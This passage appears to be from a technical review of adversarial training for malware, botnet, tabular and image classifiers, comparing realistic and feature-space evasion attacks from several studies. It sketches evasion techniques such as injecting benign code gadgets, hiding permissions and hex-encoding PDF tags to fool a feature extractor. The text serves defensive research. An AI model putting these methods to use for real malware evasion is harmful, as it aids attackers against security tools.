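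- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the attack survives any cleaning before classification, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs.

An attack can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The 2016 attack by Grosse and colleagues adds entries to an Android app's manifest without changing the app's behaviour. But a defender can detect permissions that the app never uses and delete them before classification.

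Meeting the conditions usually changes more features than the attacker intended. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that copies working code from benign Android apps into malicious ones. To add a feature that stands for a certain screen, the attack copies the command that opens the screen, the screen's code with all the functions it calls, and the statements that prepare the command's parameters. Any of this code may add further features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features and write as η. The resulting app therefore has the vector x + δ + η, where δ is the change the attacker wanted.

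Side-effect features don't follow the gradient, so they can raise or lower the malware score. The same code can have different side effects in different apps, and the attacker generally can't compute them in advance. Pierazzi and colleagues compare this with the projection step of PGD, because the attacker aims for a point outside the feasible set and ends up at a nearby point inside it. The real attack can at best match a feature-space attack that has already pushed the score as far toward benign as the feature constraints allow. Even so, in experiments on a dataset of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, the attack evaded both Drebin and its hardened version, Sec-SVM, and took only minutes per app.

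Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under constraints derived from the real ones. This is the best justification for feature-space training, because a head that makes no errors on any feature vector allowed by those constraints is also safe from real attacks. But the usual L2 or L∞ budget isn't derived from the real constraints. An attacker who copies a whole screen into an app may change many features with little effort, and x + δ + η can then lie far outside the budget. The converse, that a feature-space attack guarantees a real one, needs the stronger assumption that the attacker can produce any permitted feature vector, as with an image whose pixels the attacker can set one by one.

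### Training on unrealistic attacks in three domains

Realistic attacks are slow and require domain expertise, so Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether faster, unrealistic attacks could replace them in training. In each of three domains, they hardened one copy of a model with an unrealistic attack and another with a realistic one, using the same number of attacked examples for each. They then ran realistic attacks on both copies and on an unhardened model.

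For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack was PGD and the realistic one was FENCE. Both follow the gradient in feature space, but FENCE groups related features into families. It changes the feature with the largest gradient, then recalculates the rest of its family so that the constraints still hold. All of the FENCE examples satisfied the constraints that Dyrmishi and colleagues checked, and none of the PGD examples did. They trained a neural network on each of three botnets from the standard CTU-13 dataset, with new adversarial examples in each of 10 epochs.

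For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, for one epoch on clean sentences and four on attacked ones. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, replaces characters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms, giving "faintly executed comedy". An automatic proofreading service filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples but only 7.31% of those from TextFooler. They also tested the models against PWWS, another synonym attack, which they didn't use in training.

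For Windows malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues used a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Theirs had 100 trees and used 24,222 features. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits program files with a genetic algorithm and runs each one in an isolated machine to check that it still works. They modified 1,500 malicious training files with each attack and retrained the forest. The table shows the percentage of attacked examples that each model classified correctly.

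| Data | Attack in the test | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic attack | Hardened on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
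| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 |
| News | TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| News | PWWS | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

In Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiments, PGD training protected the botnet detectors completely, although the paper also gives the figure as 99.70%. For text, training with DeepWordBug gave between an eighth and just over half of the improvement from training with TextFooler. On malware, PGD training added 0.58 percentage points, or about six files in a test of roughly a thousand.

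They also tried two versions of a genetic feature-space attack, MoEvA2, on the malware classifier. One version enforced constraints taken from the Windows file format, such as the rule that the number of listed imports can't exceed the recorded total. All of its examples satisfied the constraints, yet retraining on them left robust accuracy at 75.75%, slightly below the unhardened forest. Retraining on examples from the version without constraints gave 75.35%. A realistic example must satisfy the known constraints, but a feature vector can satisfy all of them and still match no working program.

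Generating more unrealistic examples didn't help. Dyrmishi and colleagues extended DeepWordBug training from 5 to 20 epochs, quadrupling the number of examples, but the models never became as robust as those trained with TextFooler for 5 epochs. When they raised the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000, robust accuracy stayed flat for all three feature-space attacks. They skipped this test for botnets, where PGD had already done as well as FENCE.

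### Why the results differed

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing the direction and size of the changes each attack makes. They compare directions by cosine similarity, and measure size as a multiple of the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class. For text, they take both measurements on the model's last layer.

| Data | Similarity of direction | Size, unrealistic attack | Size, realistic attack |
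|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

On malware, AIMED moved examples about two thousand times farther than PGD did, and in a different direction. PGD changed almost all features slightly, while MoEvA2 changed only those that record how often each byte value occurs. AIMED changed byte frequencies and many features for imported functions, and it changed 266 features in every example. In the botnet data, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the bytes sent from port 443.

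These measurements are consistent with the failure on malware, but they don't explain why PGD worked so much better on botnets than DeepWordBug did on text. The directions of the changes were about equally similar in both domains, and their sizes matched better in text. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that coverage also matters. For positive film reviews, the TextFooler examples were 71.7% more spread out than the DeepWordBug examples, so training on DeepWordBug left many regions uncovered.

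A simpler explanation for the botnet result is that PGD and FENCE had the same L2 budget of 12 in training, so every FENCE example lay inside the set that PGD searched. Min-max training on the larger set should also cover the smaller one, even if PGD's own examples are unrealistic. The result supports feature-space training against an attack that also works on features, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that start from actual network traffic. The score of 100% counts only botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would get the same score. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), used to measure clean performance, can't rule this out because it doesn't depend on a threshold. For Rbot the AUC was only 63.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

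The random forest in the malware experiment has no gradient, so Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a neural network on the same data, ran PGD against the network and added the results to the forest's training set. Vectors that cross the network's decision boundary may not cross the forest's. They also retrained the forest only once instead of using continuous adversarial training, and PGD's changes were tiny compared with AIMED's. So the experiment can't separate the effect of realism from the effects of the substitute network and the size of the attack. A fairer test would attack the target classifier directly and let the feature-space attack make changes as large as the real attack's.

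The text comparison is between two kinds of problem-space attack, since DeepWordBug edits actual sentences. It shows that training on misspellings gives only part of the protection that training on synonyms gives, but it doesn't test training on perturbed features that no sentence could produce. The evidence covers three domains and a handful of attacks, so the similarity measures can suggest when training that needs less compute might work, but they can't yet predict it.

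### The same comparison on PDFs and Android apps

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, ran something closer to the fairer test. Their feature-space attack searched for the vector x that minimises

f(x) + λ · (squared distance from the original vector)

where f is the malware score of the detector under attack. It changed one feature at a time until no change helped, and repeated the search from several random starting points. Because λ was small, the attack could make large changes. The detectors were support vector machines, retrained in rounds on the attacked vectors. The realistic attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in actual PDF files and checks in an isolated machine that the malicious behaviour survives.

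Two of the detectors, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, record which structural paths exist in a PDF. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses metadata and counts of certain keywords. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to evade each detector.

| Detector | No retraining | Feature-space attack | Feature-space attack, conserved features fixed | EvadeML |
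|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numeric features | 2 | 100 | not defined | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes/no features | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Plain feature-space retraining worked fully for numeric PDFRate and gave large but incomplete gains for the two structural detectors, so the failure in the Windows experiment doesn't hold for malware in general. But after retraining, Hidost and numeric PDFRate caught noticeably less ordinary malware at very low false positive rates. Converting PDFRate's numbers to yes/no values that record whether each was zero made the detector fully robust to EvadeML without any attack in training.

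Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, repeated the comparison on Android. They used the same feature search and a second feature-space attack that sets randomly chosen features to their minimum or maximum. Their test attacks changed real apps, for example by encrypting text in the code or by writing permission requests under a different tag. The three detectors were Drebin, a neural network using Drebin's features, and MaMaDroid, which records how often control passes between packages of code. The table shows some of their results, again as the percentage of 100 malicious apps that the detector still caught.

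| Detector and attack | No retraining | Feature search | Random feature changes | The real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, encrypted text | 80 | 78 | 85 | 92 |
| Drebin, hidden permissions | 42 | 53 | 55 | 88 |
| Neural network, hidden permissions | 61 | 50 | 62 | 88 |
| MaMaDroid, code moved at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| MaMaDroid, code moved using statistics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |

Feature-space retraining usually worked less well than retraining on the real attack, and sometimes it made the detector worse than before. For example, the neural network lost 11 points against hidden permissions after retraining on the feature search. Berger and colleagues suggest that unrealistic examples can bias a classifier toward data it will never receive.

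MaMaDroid is the clearest example of how a constraint can separate the two kinds of attack. Its features are transition probabilities, and the probabilities of all transitions out of a given package must add up to 1. An attacker who moves code between packages lowers some of these probabilities and raises others. The feature search changed one probability at a time, in steps of 0.01, so it couldn't reproduce these simultaneous changes.

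### Conserved features

Tong and colleagues responded to the weakness of feature-space training by adding a little domain knowledge. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function. In a PDF that runs a harmful script when opened, the structural path to that script is conserved, as are some paths the script needs to work. A procedure for finding conserved features identified 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features, 7 of Hidost's 961 and 4 of the 135 in yes/no PDFRate.

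Retraining then works as before, except that the attack cannot change the conserved features. Without this rule, the attack can delete the path to the script and produce the feature vector of a harmless file, which retraining labels as malicious. Keeping 8 features fixed raised SL2013's robustness from 62% to 87%, and keeping 7 fixed raised Hidost's from 70% to 100%. Keeping these features fixed also recovered some of the detection that plain feature-space retraining had lost at low false positive rates.

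A feature can be informative without being conserved. Whether a PDF names an author is strongly correlated with malice, but only because malware writers rarely add a name, which they could easily do. When Tong and colleagues used an L1 penalty to select 8 features for SL2013 by statistics alone, only 3 of the 8 were conserved, and the resulting detector was easy to evade. A classifier that used only the 8 conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of 4%.

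The choice of which features to fix affects the results in ways that are hard to predict. Tong and colleagues also tried fixing only the features related to JavaScript, as an expert might. SL2013 then reached 100%, better than with all 8 conserved features, but Hidost reached only 53%, worse than with no fixed features. Tong and colleagues define conserved features only for binary data and note that continuous features may not have a useful equivalent.

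A conserved feature can also remain in the file but go undetected by the extractor. Tong and colleagues exploited a flaw in an implementation of PDFRate by writing tags such as /JavaScript in hexadecimal. The malicious code still ran, but the extractor no longer recognised the tags. A yes/no PDFRate classifier trained only on conserved features then caught none of the files. The classifier that used all the features, with the conserved ones held fixed during retraining, still caught 98%.

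The same heads also caught every example from MalGAN, a neural network that generates additional features for malware, while those retrained on EvadeML caught none in most cases. Tong and colleagues didn't build PDFs for MalGAN, but they count the attack as realistic because it only adds features, which an attacker could do by adding objects to a file. Training on a realistic attack that covers only some of the attacker's options can therefore protect less well than training on a feature-space attack that searches more widely.

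### Keeping the search within the constraints

Fixing individual features doesn't handle equations that link them, such as the one for bytes and connections. An attack can satisfy these equations by correcting the vector after every step, so that the next step starts from a valid point. Simonetto and colleagues describe *CAPGD*, a constrained version of PGD that combines such corrections with a penalty for broken constraints. A developer who doesn't know all the rules can infer some from data. *CaFA* (2025) mines constraints from example records and, when necessary, uses a logic solver to change an attacked record so that it satisfies them.

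Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much this matters for financial data. In their loan records, the monthly instalment follows from the loan amount, interest rate and term by a fixed formula. They ran a gradient attack on a neural network with an L∞ budget of 0.1 and counted the attacked records that both changed the prediction and satisfied every constraint. When they ran the attack without enforcing the constraints and discarded the invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 remained. Recomputing the instalment after every step raised the count to 2,071. When they also barred the attack from changing fields that a borrower can't control, such as credit bureau records, the count rose to 2,832.3.

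The weaker attacker succeeded more often because the extra rule raised the share of valid records from 78% to 100%. The rule probably did this by keeping the attack away from fields covered by other constraints, such as the rule that open accounts can't exceed total accounts. But a valid record isn't necessarily one that an attacker could produce. On a dataset of online card payments, the same rule cut the number of valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model relied there on features that the attacker couldn't change.

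Discarding invalid examples after an attack can make a vulnerable model look safe. Robustness to unconstrained attacks doesn't reliably indicate robustness to attacks that respect the constraints either. Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between the two across the ordinarily trained networks in *TabularBench*. Speed is a weak reason to leave constraints out of some attacks, since *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) added a constraint step to two black-box attacks and found that it took little extra time.

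An attack that keeps feature vectors valid may still be weaker than one that edits real files. Simonetto and colleagues used the same Windows malware data as Dyrmishi and colleagues, and five kinds of neural network kept 93% to 97% robust accuracy without adversarial training. Their attack obeyed seven constraints and could change a feature vector by an L2 distance of at most 0.5. AIMED, which edits the files themselves, had brought the random forest down to 76.25%. The models differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but high robust accuracy against small, valid changes to the features is weak evidence that a classifier can withstand a program that rewrites the file.

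Adversarial training often helps against constrained attacks. On loan data, it raised the robust accuracy of one network in *TabularBench* from 7.9% to 70.3%, and of another from 0% to 63.0%. But training failed for two of the five designs, whose clean accuracy fell from 66.4% to 15.6% and from 67.4% to zero. Zeng and colleagues also found an improvement on loan data, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which describes how well a model ranks rare bad cases above good ones. Under the constrained attack, that area rose from 0.105 to 0.316, compared with about 0.20 for random ranking.

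The evidence is weaker that constraints on the training attack cause such improvements. Zeng and colleagues don't say whether their training examples obeyed the constraints. In the botnet experiment, training with PGD and with FENCE, the constrained attack, gave equal robustness, but clean AUC was 0.7 to 6.8 points lower with FENCE than with PGD across all three datasets. That comparison somewhat favours PGD, because Dyrmishi and colleagues stopped each PGD attack as soon as it succeeded, which is known to protect clean accuracy.

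## Training malware detectors on attacks against real programs

A developer who knows how attackers edit programs can use the same edits in the training attack, instead of guessing which feature vectors are possible. Every attacked example then corresponds to a program that still works. Developers usually do this through rounds of adversarial retraining. In each round, the developer runs the attack on malicious programs until the current detector labels them benign or the attack reaches its limit, then extracts the edited programs' features and retrains the detector on them.

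Rebuilding a program and extracting its features after every edit would be very slow. For Android, McFadden and colleagues limited the edits to adding gadgets, self-contained pieces of code copied from benign apps. They worked out beforehand which Drebin features each of 3,143 gadgets adds and ruled out combinations whose code would conflict. Their attacks can therefore edit feature vectors directly and still produce only vectors that match an app someone could build. The results depend on the recorded features for each gadget being correct.

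### A learned attacker and a greedy one

McFadden and colleagues compared two attacks, APG and REPLICANT. APG, the code-copying attack that Pierazzi and colleagues built, ranks gadgets by how much each lowers the malware score and adds the best ones first. It is deterministic, so against a given detector it keeps choosing from a small group of gadgets. REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards to choose the next gadget based on the app's current features. In the version used for training, the reward is the drop in malware score after each gadget. While it is learning, the network picks gadgets partly at random, so it tries many combinations.

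In each of 15 rounds, McFadden and colleagues trained a new REPLICANT attacker against the current detector and kept every distinct attacked example produced during its training. Successful attacks became scarce as the detector improved. With a fixed amount of attacker training, the number of new examples fell from 15,776 in the first round to 82 in the last. The team therefore doubled the attacker's training every five rounds, which produced 3,444 new examples in round 11 and 221 in round 15.

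McFadden and colleagues used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. They trained detectors on apps from 2021 or 2022, then attacked the detectors with malware from the following two years. Both attackers had full access to the detector. The table shows the attack success rate in percent after 15 rounds, averaged over ten repetitions and both training years.

| Detector | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by APG | Trained on APG, attacked by APG | Trained on APG, attacked by REPLICANT |
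|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Sec-SVM | 8.9 | 9.3 | 49.3 | 48.4 |
| Random forest | 1.9 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 77.4 |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2 | 17.2 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| RAMDA | 16.0 | 14.0 | 19.6 | 86.9 |
| HCC | 18.2 | 51.2 | 46.6 | 25.7 |
| DRMD | 7.6 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 86.4 |
| Mean | 9.9 | 16.3 | 35.6 | 62.4 |

DeepDrebin, RAMDA and HCC are neural networks of different designs, and DRMD is a detector trained by reinforcement learning. On average, training on REPLICANT gave better protection than training on APG against both attackers, including APG itself. However, DeepDrebin and HCC did slightly better against APG after training on APG, although the confidence intervals overlap. APG still succeeded against HCC about half the time after either kind of training.

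The linear SVM has a large effect on the averages because 15 rounds of APG training gave it no protection. With the SVM included, APG's mean success is 16.3% after training on REPLICANT and 35.6% after training on APG. Without it, the difference is much smaller, at 17% and 25%. The difference in REPLICANT's success doesn't depend on the SVM. Without it, REPLICANT still evades APG-trained detectors 56% of the time and REPLICANT-trained ones 10%.

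McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage. APG's examples follow a few paths from detected to undetected malware, so the detector learns to block those paths, but REPLICANT then finds others. The random forest's results fit this explanation well, since training on APG's examples cut APG's success rate to 7.8% but left REPLICANT's at 77.4%. Al-Dujaili's group had earlier found something similar with Windows programs, where the search that produced the most varied examples gave the broadest protection. REPLICANT's long learning phase may also produce many more examples than a greedy attack, so the number of examples, as well as their variety, could explain the result.

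APG and REPLICANT choose from the same gadgets. McFadden and colleagues describe APG as an unseen attacker for the detectors trained on REPLICANT, but only its search method is new, not the set of changes it can make. The 16.3% result is therefore little evidence of how the detectors would perform against attackers who can make other changes.

### The cost on ordinary apps

Training on REPLICANT lowered ordinary performance. McFadden and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In the first month after training, mean F1 was 80.4 without hardening, 74.8 after training on REPLICANT and 77.3 after training on APG.

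Three detectors account for nearly all of the loss from REPLICANT training. Sec-SVM fell from 78.7 to 60.8, DRMD from 76.8 to 65.9 and the linear SVM from 81.7 to 73.7. The random forest lost only 1.5 points and was also the hardest detector to evade, so robustness didn't always require a large loss. A developer would have good reason to prefer the forest to Sec-SVM, even though Sec-SVM was designed for robustness.

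Even without an attack, unhardened detectors trained on 2021 apps missed 64% of malware from 2022, 87% from 2023 and 95% from 2024, averaged over three feature sets. The attack success rates exclude these misses because McFadden and colleagues attacked only malware that every classifier had detected.

### Giving the attacker new code

To test protection against new capabilities, McFadden and colleagues repeated the hardening with half of the gadgets withheld. The first attacker had only the gadgets used in training. The researchers then added the withheld gadgets in steps of 10% of the full set and trained a new attacker at each step.

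| Training attack | REPLICANT's success with the training half | REPLICANT's success with all gadgets |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| APG | 49.5% | 96.1% |

Training on REPLICANT still gave better protection at every step, but by the end the advantage was only about five points. When McFadden and colleagues trained with the full set of gadgets, the same attacker succeeded only 9.9% of the time. So the detectors could learn to resist the withheld gadgets, but not from training on the other half.

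The withheld gadgets, like those used in training, added benign code to a malicious app. A linear head shows how such gadgets can still defeat the training. Suppose two features each have a weight of −0.9, so adding either one makes an app look much more benign. If the training gadgets can add only the first feature, training will push its weight toward zero but not the second's. Training may even make the head rely more on the second feature, since that feature still separates benign apps from every attacked example. An attacker who finds a gadget with the second feature can then easily evade the detector.

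This counts as a realistic test on an unseen attack, since attackers can copy code from any benign app they can download. As McFadden and colleagues point out, the attack success rates in *REPLICANT* are specific to one collection of gadgets. A better collection could raise them.

### Keeping a hardened detector up to date

Security companies retrain detectors regularly because both malware and benign software change. McFadden and colleagues simulated three years of this retraining with active learning. Each month, they added the 400 new apps that the detector was least certain about, correctly labelled, to its training data. In another version, they also ran a round of REPLICANT attacks on that month's malware and added the resulting examples. The table shows averages over the three years.

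| Detector | F1 | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening, no updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates only | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened once, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened once, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly updates with new attacked examples | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Detectors needed updates to catch new malware, but updating a hardened detector on ordinary data alone removed some of its resistance to attacks. Adding attacked examples to each update kept the attack success rate below 1% and lowered F1 by less than one point compared with ordinary updates.

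However, the attackers in this test kept the policies they had learned in the original training period, while the detector changed every month. In the earlier test, an attacker trained specifically against a hardened detector had succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the attacker with a fixed policy here. The experiment shows that ordinary updates can bring back old weaknesses, but it doesn't establish whether monthly hardening would hold off an attacker who also retrains every month.

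### Hardening part of a commercial antivirus

McFadden and colleagues took the 15-round procedure from *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024), which hardened a machine-learning component of a commercial antivirus product. The component reads a report of what a Windows program does when it runs in a sandbox, an isolated test machine. The report includes the files and registry keys the program used, the commands it ran and the system functions it called.

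Their attacker, also trained by reinforcement learning, could add entries of any type but could not remove any. It could replace any entry except the names of system functions, because replacing those might break the program. When it renamed a file, it changed the name throughout the report so that the report still described a possible run.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues edited the sandbox reports rather than the programs. Each sandbox run took 150 seconds, and they estimated that a full training session with real programs would take about seven years, compared with 45 hours for editing reports. They argue that this favours defenders, because an attacker has to produce a working program, while a defender needs only the report that such a program would generate. Using a handful of programs, they checked that the edits could be carried out in practice.

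For comparison, they also hardened the detector with conventional gradient-based attacks. The table shows how often a new attacker, trained from scratch, evaded each version with up to 1,000 or 2,000 edits. An average report had about 1,000 entries, so these limits allowed very large changes.

| Training | Success with 1,000 edits | Success with 2,000 edits | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
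| Gradient-based attacks | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Realistic edits | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

Adversarial training cut the attack success rate against a second detector, which identified the malware family, from almost 100% to at most 0.5%. Clean accuracy didn't fall for either detector.

The final test had to use a newly trained attacker. After retraining in each of the 15 rounds, the detector's accuracy on the latest attacker's examples was close to 100%, but in the early rounds the next attacker could still evade it. A developer who tested only on the stored examples would have judged the detector robust far too soon.

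Before hardening, the detector relied heavily on file entries, which an attacker can easily rename. Afterwards, registry keys and system functions mattered more. In the detector for malware families, the most important category became system functions, the only entries the attacker could not replace. Retraining had shifted weight towards features similar to Tong and colleagues' conserved features.

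Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a detector is robust with probability p exactly when the best possible attacker's average reward is 1 − p. This holds because the attacker receives a reward of 1 for each evasion and 0 otherwise, so its average reward equals its success rate. Applying the theorem requires the best possible attacker, and a reinforcement-learning agent may be weaker. The 0.0% is therefore a strong test result for one set of edits rather than a proof of robustness.

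The task was also narrower than the Android task. All 17,600 malicious programs came from three families, which Tsingenopoulos and colleagues chose because their malware shows its harmful behaviour without an internet connection. Three familiar families may be much easier to recognise after an attack than the full range of malware from later years. This could be one reason attack success fell to almost zero here but stayed near 10% for the Android detectors.

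### Detectors that read raw bytes

Some malware detectors learn directly from the bytes of a program file instead of a hand-made list of features. MalConv, a neural network, converts each byte into a short vector of learned numbers and classifies the file from those vectors. An attack on such a detector has to change the file itself. In principle this avoids the inverse mapping problem, since every sequence of bytes is a possible file, but changing even one byte can stop a program from working.

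In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained MalConv against three attacks that preserve a program's behaviour. The first replaces instructions with equivalent ones, the second moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, and the third adds bytes at the end of the file. All three use MalConv's gradient to choose changes that make the file look benign.

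The main obstacle was computing time. The instruction attack had previously taken over an hour per program, and one pass through the training data would have needed about 31 years of computation. Lucas and colleagues sped up the code, stopped each training attack after at most ten passes over the program instead of 200, and spread the work across 13 servers. A pass through the training data then took one to ten days.

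Lucas and colleagues tested on 100 malicious programs, with up to 200 passes per attack. In the best cases, training against an attack reduced its success rate from 90% to 5% for attacks that moved code, from 26% to 6% for those that replaced instructions, and from 84% to 30% for those that added bytes. Training on short attacks protected against much longer ones, and training on changes that enlarged the file by 1% also protected against changes of up to 5%. But when training included larger additions at the end of the file, the share of ordinary malware detected at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 96% to 17%.

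Training on random edits gave little protection. When Lucas and colleagues moved code at random in training, the attack's success rate fell only from 90% to 78%, whereas training on edits guided by the gradient cut it to 13%. Replacing instructions at random had no effect. These results qualify the case for variety in *REPLICANT*. A wide range of edited programs helps only if many of them are close to getting past the current detector.

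Protection also carried over unevenly between attacks. The table shows the most robust network from each kind of training in a follow-up by Lucas, Lin and colleagues, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024). For moved code and added bytes, the attack could enlarge the file by 5%. The last column gives the share of unattacked malware detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

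| Training | Replaced instructions succeed | Moved code succeeds | Added bytes succeed | Ordinary malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Replaced instructions | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Moved code | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% |
| Added bytes | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% |
| All three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% |
| Blocks of altered bytes | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% |

Training on replaced instructions gave the network almost no protection against added bytes. Training on all three attacks lowered the highest attack success rate to 33%. In the 2023 experiments, Lucas and colleagues also tested a network trained on all three against edits absent from its training, such as renaming or adding sections of the file. It classified 49% of the attacked programs correctly, compared with 23% for the original network, but about half of the attacks still succeeded.

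### Better results from programs that don't work

Training on unrealistic attacks can work better than training on realistic ones. GreedyBlock, the method in the last row of the table, changes bytes without regard to whether the program still runs. It finds between one and five blocks of bytes that strongly influence the network's decision, then follows the gradient to change them and cause an error. Lucas and colleagues trained on programs changed this way and got a worst-case attack success of 17%, half the rate after training on all three real attacks. Ordinary detection was also better, and training took about 11 days of computation instead of 173. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hold that developers should train on every change an attacker can make, and possibly on no others, but these results are evidence against excluding other changes.

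An earlier version of the method, which scattered the altered bytes across the file, left the most successful attack with a 79% success rate and cut detection of ordinary malware to 76%. Lucas and colleagues grouped the bytes into blocks because the attacks that move code or add bytes also produce blocks of evasive bytes. The broken programs can't run, but they share this grouping with the real attacks, and that is the similarity that matters to the network. This fits Dyrmishi and colleagues' explanation of their own results, which was based on the direction and size of the changes.

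Several other changes may have contributed to GreedyBlock's result. Lucas and colleagues altered only one example in each batch instead of half, trained for up to three passes through the data, and used dropout, which randomly blanks out part of the network's input during training so that the network can't depend on a few bytes. They also trained 375 networks with different settings and reported the one that did best against the same three attacks on the same 100 programs. The 17% is therefore probably somewhat optimistic, and none of the three attacks counts as unseen.

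## Training on top of image encoders and input filters

Image classifiers avoid some difficulties of malware detection, because any grid of pixel values is a valid image and image encoders have gradients. But the attacker's budget applies to pixels (for example, an L∞ limit of 8/255), while a head trained on its own has to withstand changes in features. Before training only the head, a developer has to know how far a permitted pixel change can move the features.

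### How far a pixel change can move the features

Suppose the encoder φ never stretches distances by more than a factor L. Then for any two images z and z′,

‖φ(z′) − φ(z)‖ ≤ L · ‖z′ − z‖

The factor L is a Lipschitz constant of the encoder, so changing the image by at most ε moves the feature vector by at most Lε. A head that gives the correct label everywhere within that distance of the original features is safe from every pixel attack of size at most ε. For a linear head and L2 distances, the clean margin only needs to exceed Lε‖w‖₂. The developer could then train on stored features and still have a guarantee about images.

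In practice, Lε is usually far too large to use. The simplest way to get a valid L for a deep encoder is to bound how much each layer can stretch distances and multiply the bounds. With 20 layers that each stretch distances by at most 1.5, the product is about 3,300. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 change of about 12. The head would then have to withstand any feature change of size up to about 40,000. The true stretch is normally much smaller than the product, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most.

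Even the exact L can overstate how far an attacker can move the features. Suppose an encoder maps two pixels (z₁, z₂) to two features x = (10z₁, z₂), so that L = 10. With ε = 0.1, the bound allows the features to move by 1 in any direction, but the attacker can move the second feature by only 0.1. If that feature is 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, a head that uses only the second feature is safe. A developer who trained with a feature budget of 1 would wrongly conclude that the second feature was useless. L also has to hold for every possible image, so one region where the encoder is very sensitive raises the budget everywhere.

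Calculating L more carefully would not help for ordinary encoders such as DINOv2, because real pixel attacks already move the features far enough to make the head misclassify.

Developers can measure how far attacks move the features instead of calculating a bound. In *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) attacked images in 500 batches of 100 and recorded how far the features after the network's first layer moved. They used the result to set the budget for attacks on those features. A measured budget can be much smaller than Lε, but the guarantee is lost because the budget covers only movements no larger than those the test attacks produced.

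### Three places to run the training attack

The developer can attack the stored features, attack the pixels through a frozen encoder, or attack the pixels and update the encoder along with the head. The table shows how many passes through the encoder each option requires for one training image over 50 epochs, with ten PGD steps per epoch.

| Training attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Protection against pixel attacks |
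|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 1 | 0 | guaranteed only if the head withstands every feature change that pixels can cause |
| Pixels, frozen encoder | 550 | 500 | tested on real images, but only the head can adapt |
| Pixels, trainable encoder | 550 | 550 | tested on real images, and the encoder can adapt too |

If the attack still starts from the pixels, freezing the encoder saves about 5% of the computation, because it removes only the final backward pass in each epoch. Moving the attack to the features saves much more.

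Adversarial training on pixels gives no guarantee, whether it updates the encoder or only the classifier, because PGD can miss the worst change to an image. If an attacked picture of a cat and a clean picture of a dog produce the same features, only a change to the encoder can separate them. But updating the encoder needs more memory and can overfit when labelled images are scarce.

### Heads that inherit robustness from the encoder

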